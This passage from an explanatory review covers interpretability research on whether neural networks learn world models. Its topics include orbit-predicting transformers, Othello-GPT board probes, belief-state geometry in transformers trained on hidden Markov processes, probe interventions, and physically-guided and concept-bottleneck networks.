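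Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, briefly training it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. When they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search instead returned a different formula for each of five samples, which the paper calls galaxies. These formulas included cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

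The researchers used a control to confirm that the task was feasible. They gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their experiment doesn't quite support this. The five galaxies were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The network still failed to learn Newton's law, but since the samples differed only by chance, the changing formulas more likely mean that no short formula describes what it computes.

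### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might organise its values around the state of the solar system and still do badly on forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when many fit the data. If a network has organised what it learned around the state of a process, it should generalise correctly from a few examples of a new task that depends on that state. The probe tests for this generalisation and, despite its name, doesn't read intermediate values.

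Their simplest case, the lattice, has a counter that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. Each move is "left", "right" or "stay", and the counter can't move off either end. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" leads to position 3. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of its final position.
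3. Record the network's predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

How often two predictions agree depends on what the network goes by:

| The network goes by | "right" and "right, right, left" (same position) | "right" and "right, right" (different positions) |
|---|---|---|
| The position | Always agree | Agree half the time |
| Which moves are legal | Always agree | Always agree |
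| The exact sequence | Agree half the time | Agree half the time |

In the first row, positions 2 and 3 agree half the time because they get the same random label half the time. In the second row, the network can't distinguish them at all, since all three moves are legal at both. The two scores measure these two kinds of agreement:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

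R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states. A network that relies on which moves are legal scores lower on D-IB, while one that relies on the exact sequence of moves scores lower on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect.

On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Each model's top prediction was always a legal move, so both passed the usual test for such models perfectly. That test is very weak here because staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also pass.

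For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers fine-tuned the network on random weighted sums of the state variables and checked whether similar states received similar predictions. Orbits in similar states often received different predictions, and orbits in very different states received similar ones. A second network, trained only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, gave nearly identical results.

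### Force or ellipse

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the trained network. A linear probe could predict a bin's true coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

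They studied the cause in a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave. With V bins and D training examples, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Increasing the embedding length beyond eight hardly helped. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network needs distances to compute forces. This may be too strong, since the original network could not have predicted orbits so accurately without recovering positions in some form, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may store them non-linearly.

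The network can also be given continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this gave worse predictions. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small mistakes grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect ones. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

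Even then, what the network represented depended on how many past positions it received. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes and its orientation:

| Past positions received | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to predict the next one by Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, and with GM for the strength of the star's gravity,

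next ≈ 2 · current − previous − (GM · Δt² / r³) · current

A planet on a circular orbit with radius 1 and GM = 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of Δt = 0.2. If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's gravity pulls it 0.04 inward, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

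The network with 100 positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse. A network that learns the ellipse has still learned true structure, because a single planet does follow one. Newton's law applies more widely, for instance to several bodies that attract one another. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

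The scores of about 0.9 matter for interpreting probes in general because they are high, yet they are for the description that the network apparently relies on less. An R² of 0.9 is higher than the squared correlation that Lees and colleagues obtained for any layer of soil. The scores are high because the two descriptions are closely related. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the planet's current position determines the force, and its position and velocity determine the ellipse. Anyone who had looked only for forces in the 100-position network could have reported a success and missed the better match.

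Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the force or the ellipse, so they showed which one a linear probe reads more precisely, but not which one the network uses. They also didn't apply the inductive bias probe to their networks. Two positions are enough only because the star's mass never changes in their data. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and a network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly the path bends.

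### The board behind a list of moves

The state of the board game Othello is much easier to define than that of a solar system. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written game lists only the squares played, such as D3 then C5, so a reader has to replay the moves to work out the colours of the discs.

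In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. They generated the games by choosing legal moves at random and gave the network neither the rules nor the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That network made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on the full test set.

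They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. That high error on the untrained network suggests that the probe wasn't working out the state of the squares entirely by itself.

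To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its intermediate values until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and extra moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have memorised the legal moves, it reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

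The earlier probes had needed a hidden layer only because the researchers were trying to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75%.

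We can see why by writing m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m · t, where 1 means black. If the network stores m and t separately, no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about 76% of the time, close to the observed result. The electric charges in graph networks may have caused a similar problem, since a force is also a field multiplied by a sign.

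Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one rule for legal moves instead of one for black and one for white. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and give an example from Newton's law of gravitation. A neuron that holds the square of a distance represents distance non-linearly, but the law uses the squared distance.

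The linear code also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's values at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did.

Researchers have since found representations of the board in many other networks. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board even from a single-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that they learned highly similar board features.

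In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a network's representation of the board depends on the names of the squares. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the 64 names scrambled. The network learned the same board representation for both versions, up to a rotation. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after the best rotation, where 1 means identical. Fitting a rotation to random directions gives only 0.68, so the fitting alone doesn't explain the match. A single rotation also converted the network's values for an ordinary game into values that gave nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled one, at every layer except the last.

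They also mixed ordinary Othello with games with different rules, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from the ordinary game's probe could change the board in these games almost as well as directions from those games' own probes. This suggests the network uses much the same values for "mine" and "yours" under different rules.

### Boards with the same legal moves

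OthelloGPT seems to find legal moves both from its internal board and by simpler rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that this account is incomplete, because from about the middle of the game the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions at that stage. They averaged 0.11 errors when checked against the changed board, compared with 1.99 without the change.

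Vafa and colleagues extended this criticism by fine-tuning networks trained on Othello to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had recovered enough of the board to play legally. They then used the inductive bias probe to test how well the networks distinguished pairs of different boards. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves, and the four other architectures showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves.

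This is plausible, but boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, and a network that represents every disc would then give them more similar predictions. A network can also score low on the inductive bias probe while representing the board accurately. If it also stores other information, such as the order of the moves, it can give different predictions for two games that reach the same board. A probe for the board can ignore this extra information, but a network fine-tuned on 100 examples may use it.

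Two of the paper's other results support this more moderate reading. The transformer trained on Othello scored no better on the inductive bias probe than the same network without that training (0.70 against 0.71 for respecting the state, and 0.62 against 0.84 for distinguishing states). Yet the training helped greatly on new tasks that depended on the board. For example, accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs was 96% with the earlier training and 75% without it. So the network had learned something useful about the board that the two scores didn't reflect. The scores also came from openings of at most ten moves, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the game.

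In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) compared how well probes read individual squares. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But the probes still did better than chance, so the network kept some information it didn't need for the next prediction.

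The researchers explain this by separating the influence of training on a value into three parts:

- **Direct learning** improves the prediction of the very next move.
- **Pre-caching** improves later predictions, because later steps can look up values computed now.
- **Circuit sharing** occurs because the network uses the same parameters at every move, so a calculation learned for moments when a square matters also runs when it doesn't.

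The researchers retrained the network and measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each moved it towards its final representation of each square. Direct learning contributed to squares that affected the next move, but had no detectable effect on the others. Pre-caching and circuit sharing did contribute to those other squares. This accounts for both sides of the dispute, because the network represents the board, but most reliably where the next move depends on it.

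Othello-GPT still gives some probability to illegal moves, even when it represents the board well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up this probability across all illegal moves and found that it was low early in the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Li and colleagues' 0.01% error rate doesn't reflect this because it is based only on the top prediction.

### Data, architecture and task

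The choice of training games also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second network on games from Othello championships, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The best non-linear probe was wrong for 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues recount a 2024 study in which a championship-trained network didn't treat the same board as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position.

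One explanation is that experts never play most legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a study of chess, points out that a network trained to predict expert moves can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The study therefore also trains networks to predict all the legal moves at once, or to output the board state as they play. But the championship set also had only about 112,000 training games instead of 20 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of strategy from the effect of the amount of data.

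The form of the data can also hide a variable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied networks that control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Each network has an internal model that predicts how its intermediate values will change after an action. They ran this model forward by itself and compared its predictions with the values the network computed from the real observations. The predictions were much more accurate in networks that received positions and velocities directly than in those that received images. A single image doesn't show velocity, and the networks estimated it poorly from several images.

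Some of the image-based networks still earned high rewards. To see how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took one of the methods, TD-MPC2, removed the parts trained to predict reward and choose actions, and planned with the internal model alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply, so the removed parts had been compensating for the poor model. In a version trained on 30 tasks, the reward on a task was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the internal model (−0.11). Training does little to make a model learn the right dynamics if the task can be done without them.

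An LSTM must carry everything it will need from one step to the next, whereas a transformer can look back at the original moves. Teoh and colleagues argue that transformers therefore have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. This fits the lattice results, where the transformer consistently scored below the recurrent networks. In Othello, however, the LSTM scored lower than the transformer on both parts of the inductive bias probe, so recurrence isn't a general solution.

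Teoh and colleagues instead changed what the transformer learns to predict. The transformer still predicts the next item in the sequence, but a small extra network also has to predict the transformer's next hidden state from the current one and that item. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the hidden state must contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future, so the transformer can no longer leave some of it to be looked up later. But the proof doesn't determine which variables the hidden state uses. For a planet orbiting a star of known mass, the hidden state could hold the planet's position and velocity, or its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, and either pair would allow both predictions to be perfect.

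## Should a model hold the state of the process or a belief about it?

A list of Othello moves determines the colour of every disc, so a network can in principle represent the exact board. In many other processes, the observations don't determine the state. If a gauge misses some storms, for example, its rain record doesn't determine how much water the soil holds. A model can then do no better than keep a probability for each possible state. Researchers can calculate these probabilities using probability theory, so they know in advance which internal values to look for in a network that predicts well.

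They usually do this with a hidden Markov model, a process with a fixed set of states and a fixed set of symbols. At every step, the process emits a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves to another. The probabilities of the symbols and moves depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but never the states. The belief state is the list of probabilities of the states, given all the symbols so far. ("Belief" is only the technical term for such a list, and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.)

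Suppose a switch has two states. At each step it stays put with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. It emits "A" with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise emits "B". If both states are equally likely at first and the first symbol is A, then:

1. The probability of state 1 together with an A is 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, and for state 2 it is 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15.
2. The belief in state 1 is therefore 0.4/0.55 = 0.727.
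3. The switch may flip before the next symbol, so the belief for the next step is 0.727 · 0.9 + 0.273 · 0.1 = 0.682.
4. The probability that the next symbol is also A is 0.682 · 0.8 + 0.318 · 0.3 = 0.641.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) explains that the best prediction averages the symbol probabilities over the uncertainty about the state, as step 4 does. The belief for the next step contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore compares transformers with this belief instead of with the true state, which the visible symbols generally don't reveal.

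The general rule for updating a belief η, written as a row of probabilities, after seeing a symbol x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. For the switch, T(A) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T(A) gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the total of 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318), as before.

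### The pattern that beliefs form

With two states, we can plot each belief as a point on a line from 0 to 1. After two symbols, the four possible points are 0.179 for BB, 0.404 for AB, 0.505 for BA and 0.781 for AA. The order matters because the switch may have flipped since the earlier symbol.

With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. For any number of states, the shape is called a simplex. The Mess3 process has three states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol 85% of the time. Starting from the centre, an A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A moves it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), but a B moves it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

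An A shrinks the whole triangle to a small, distorted copy near the first corner. B and C do the same at the other two corners. Each further symbol makes copies of these copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Such an intricate figure is unlikely to appear in a network by accident, so it is a good thing to look for.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences without giving it the states. They then fitted a linear probe, by ordinary regression, to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers that the final layer holds at each position. The predicted beliefs formed the fractal when plotted. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions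 improved. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so it can't produce the fractal from unrelated numbers.

Mess3 is a fairly easy case, however, because its beliefs can be calculated from the probabilities of the next symbol, and vice versa. The same is true of the switch, where the probability of an A is 0.3 + 0.5p and p is the belief in state 1. Any accurate predictor therefore has to contain the belief in some form, and the fractal might just be a picture of the network's predictions for the next symbol.

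A second process, RRXOR, shows the difference between a belief state and a prediction of the next symbol. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must retain it to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol.

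For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered points matched those between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and those between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers explain that the final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so distinctions that matter later can disappear before that layer.

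This is better evidence than the fractal that the network represents more than its next output. It is less well controlled, because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many numbers to work with, and the tests with held-out and mismatched beliefs were for Mess3. Still, the error for RRXOR also fell as the network learned to predict. The network also didn't have to represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that a researcher built by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

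### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works through the symbols one at a time, whereas a layer of a transformer processes them all at once. The part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions, called attention, can only add up a contribution from each one. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the natural way to approximate a belief under this restriction. Start with the belief before any symbols, then add a separate correction for each symbol, calculated as if it were the only one:

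belief ≈ P(state) + Σ [P(state | one symbol) − P(state)]

For the switch, an A adds 0.227 to the belief in state 1 when it appears, and this correction is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step. The table compares the sum with the exact belief after the last symbol.

| Symbols | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| A, B | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| A, A | 0.851 | 0.909 |
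| A, A, A | 0.905 | 1.055 |

The last sum isn't a possible probability, so a further step has to map the sums back into the triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The values after attention formed a fractal that matched the sums, and the feed-forward network then warped it into the pattern of exact beliefs.

The theory also predicts how much attention each earlier symbol should receive. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the weight should change by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, and the trained networks followed this closely. The factor is negative when x is above one third. A switch that usually flips has a similar pattern, where an A one step ago suggests state 2 now and an A two steps ago suggests state 1. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with a single attention unit, or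 head, represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Networks with two heads could use one for positive corrections and the other for negative ones, and they matched the theory.

Predicting a failure and its remedy from the equations is impressive, but the theory has gaps. The sums match the values after attention well only when each state emits its own symbol between about 20% and 60% of the time, a range that excludes the 2024 experiment, where the figure was 85%. Piotrowski and colleagues can also explain little about how the feed-forward network does the warping.

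The final result can be very accurate. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched that of exact Bayesian updating to within 0.000075 bits on average, for sequences up to the training length of 20 symbols. It also stayed close on sequences of 30 and 50 symbols, which suggests the transformer hadn't just memorised a rule for short ones.

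### Beliefs about states that don't exist

Different hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. For instance, we could split state 1 of the switch into two states that behave identically, and we couldn't detect the change from any amount of data. We can therefore expect a network trained on the sequences to learn only what the past implies about the future, which may not correspond to the states of the process that generated the sequences.

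Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested a more extreme case in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. A single quantum bit can generate their Bloch Walk process, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. The beliefs about that bit fill a disc instead of a triangle, and every point on the disc's edge represents certainty, whereas only the three corners of a triangle do. They trained transformers and LSTMs on the sequences, and a linear map from the networks' internal values reproduced the disc. They also tested a process called Moon, which no finite quantum system can generate, although three numbers are enough to predict it.

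To measure the match, they compared how similar each pair of beliefs was in theory and in the network. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. For approximations with ordinary states, it was between 0.36 and 0.56 on these two processes. Networks with random parameters also fit poorly. The ordinary approximations aren't a very strong comparison, because they used only the last three symbols, and a network that retains information about earlier symbols was bound to match them badly.

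The networks and their training data are entirely classical, and the disc is the most compact summary of the past that allows the best prediction. This limits what we can conclude from the triangle too, because a match with the beliefs shows that a network has captured the statistical structure of the sequences but not which mechanism produced them.

### Processes made of independent parts

Beliefs quickly become too large to store in full. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that for a realistic board game or natural language, the simplex of possible beliefs would have more dimensions than the network has numbers at each position, so the network would have to compress any representation of it.

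A belief about a process takes fewer numbers to store when the parts of the process are independent. Two switches have four joint states, so a belief about them generally takes three numbers. If the switches are independent, we can store just one probability for each switch and multiply to get the probabilities of the joint states. The difference grows rapidly with the number of parts.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. At each step, a single symbol out of 432 encoded the outputs of all five, with no sign that it had parts. A joint belief about the processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the network's values, whereas a joint belief would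 have needed 135 to contain the same share. The five beliefs also lay in planes nearly perpendicular to one another. The researchers found much the same in a network with 480 numbers per position, more than enough for the joint belief.

Keeping a separate belief about each part of a process can lose information. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a symbol reveals only that they match. Each switch is still equally likely to be on or off, so the separate beliefs don't record the new information. Shai and colleagues created a similar problem by randomly replacing some of the symbols. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training. With enough noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. The researchers see this as a built-in preference for dividing the world into parts. Another possible explanation is that separate beliefs bring most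 of the improvement in prediction, so training finds them first.

### Does the network use its beliefs?

Shai and colleagues established in 2024 that the beliefs are present, but said they hadn't tested whether the network uses them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), using the same trained Mess3 network. They changed the network's values so that a probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed as the exact formula requires. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches directly for values that control the output.

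| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after intervention | Angle to the DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Ordinary regression, the method that had revealed the fractal, read the beliefs best by far, but changing the values it relied on had virtually no effect on the output. The reason is that it gives each direction in the network's values a weight equal to

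covariance with the belief / variance

If the directions are uncorrelated, ordinary regression weights each one by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with almost no variance had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, so a tiny change along it alters the probe's reading without affecting the network's output. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. Testing on new sequences wouldn't have exposed the problem, because ordinary regression was more accurate than ridge regression on those too.

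The network uses values that carry the belief, but other values give a cleaner picture of it. The triangles that Emneby and colleagues recovered with ridge regression and DAS were visibly distorted.

Even this intervention doesn't show that the network updates a belief. The researchers intervened just before the output, where a change can affect only the next prediction, and in Mess3 the belief and that prediction determine each other. RRXOR would allow a better test, because some changes of belief there should leave the next prediction unchanged but alter a later one.

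In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) intervened at every layer of existing language models. They gave each model long sequences from hidden Markov models it had never seen, so it had to infer the rules as well as the state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs, and replacing them with beliefs from another sequence changed the predictions accordingly. But for one type of process, swapping the beliefs in the first few layers had no effect, even though those layers contained them. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe also worked well, but even replacing all of a layer's values at the probed position did not steer the output.

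Dai and colleagues also found that predictions from a short window of recent symbols had a stronger effect on Qwen's output than a belief updated step by step from estimated rules. They conclude that language models approximate beliefs with such windows instead of updating them exactly. The comparison slightly favours the window, because its values are already scores for the next symbol and so lie closer to the output. The two methods can also be hard to tell apart. In the switch example, a symbol's correction falls to about a sixth of its original size after eight steps, so an eight-symbol window misses little.

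### From toy processes to language

The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three symbols. In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so there is no correct belief to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to the text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short passages, Jerpelea pushed its internal values in one of eight directions at each token (a word or piece of a word). The direction followed a hidden Markov process, which kept the same direction 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea could calculate the exact beliefs from how likely Gemma was to write each token under each direction.

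A new transformer then learned to predict this text. A linear probe recovered the beliefs from it with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most likely state was the true one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for exact beliefs. But a control network, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states rather than only to neighbours, scored 0.41 and about 52% on the same passages. Most of the probe's success therefore requires only recognising how the current direction affects the wording. The 0.08 difference in R² is the evidence that the first network had learned the ring. This difference disappeared before the first change of direction in each passage, where knowing the ring can't help, which supports this reading.

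In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary text with no planted structure, and found 13 candidate groups of features. If a group represents a belief, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test in at least one region of their shape, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

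Levinson also tried to steer Gemma's writing with the shapes. One of the five, a triangle that seems to distinguish first, second and third person, had the highest score, 0.419. But a random group reached 0.358, so the steering result is weak. The triangle also passed the prediction test only near its corners, where the model would be almost certain of one state. In the interior, where a belief would be a mixture of states, a single feature predicted better.

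## Can known structure be built into a model, and do its values keep their meaning?

Levinson had to search Gemma for shapes that might represent beliefs, because Gemma's training hadn't given any of its values a fixed meaning. Researchers can instead decide before training what some of a model's values should stand for. They can copy known connections, as in networks wired like a fly's brain, or build in known equations, concepts or quantities such as stored water. But training still rewards accurate outputs, and a network may produce them by using a labelled value for something that has little to do with its label.

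### Internal layers tied to equations

We could push a neuron in a network to match the channel's flow, as s does in program A, by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the neuron's value differs from x + y. This wouldn't require a gauge in the channel, because the junction conserves water, so the channel's flow must equal x + y.

Ayensa-Jiménez, Doweidar and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of State Functions by Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Physically-Meaningful Internal Layers*, turn this idea into a general recipe:

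1. Choose measurable quantities for the input and the output.
2. Reserve one or more internal layers for physical quantities that are hard to measure, such as the stresses inside a solid.
3. Write the laws that connect these quantities, such as conservation of mass, as equations of the form R = 0.
4. Leave the remaining layers free to learn whatever depends on the particular material or fluid.
5. Train the network to minimise the sum of two terms:

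mean squared error of the output + p · Σ R²

The constant p sets how heavily the training punishes violations of the laws.

In their example, water flows from a narrow pipe with a cross-section of 1 m² into a wide one of 2 m². The network receives the flow rate q and predicts three pressure drops, one from friction in each pipe and one from the sudden widening. Two neurons in the first hidden layer are supposed to hold the velocities v₁ and v₂. By conservation of mass, v₁ · 1 = q and v₂ · 2 = q, so a flow rate of 4 m³/s gives velocities of 4 m/s and 2 m/s.

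Without the penalty, the two neurons differed from the true velocities by 141% and 21% on average. With it, they differed by 6% and 10%. The network predicted the pressures about equally well in both cases, with average errors of 7% or less. (Over- and underestimates can cancel in these averages.)

The penalty improved the velocities only by settling their units and which neuron held each one, not by leading the network to discover them. The first hidden layer of this network has no non-linear function, so each neuron holds some multiple of q plus a constant, with or without the penalty. A velocity is also a multiple of q, so a linear probe could have read both velocities perfectly without the penalty, as long as at least one neuron responded to q. The penalty is still useful because it makes the probe unnecessary.

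The penalty helped more when Ayensa-Jiménez and colleagues added the lengths of the two pipes to the input. The network now had to learn that the velocities depend on the flow and not on the lengths, and the penalty supplied this fact. With the penalty, the median error in the predicted pressure drop went from −17% to 1%.

They also built in a formula for the friction. With the correct formula, every error fell below 1%, and the network recovered the formula's unknown constants almost exactly. With a wrong formula, the predicted friction was too low by 37% in the narrow pipe and 17% in the wide one. Fitting the data while satisfying the false equation also distorted values whose own equations were correct. The velocities were off by 10% and 17%, and the constant for the sudden widening was off by 42%.

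*Enhancing material behavior discovery using embedding-oriented Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Internal Variables* (2025) describes the same approach for solids, with stresses as the internal values and a separate network that learns how they depend on the deformation. The physical laws constrain the internal values less here than in the pipe, because many patterns of stress can balance the same outside forces. How closely the internal values match the real stresses therefore also depends on which of these patterns the data can rule out.

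### Concepts before the answer

For many tasks, nobody has an equation, but people can name the things an expert would look for. A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for bone spurs, for instance. A concept bottleneck model has to predict such concepts first and then work out its answer from them:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept, and ŷ is the answer. The network g is the concept encoder, and f is the label predictor, often a weighted sum. Training needs images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Researchers can train g and f separately, with f trained on the labelled concepts, or jointly, on a loss that combines errors in the concepts and the answer.

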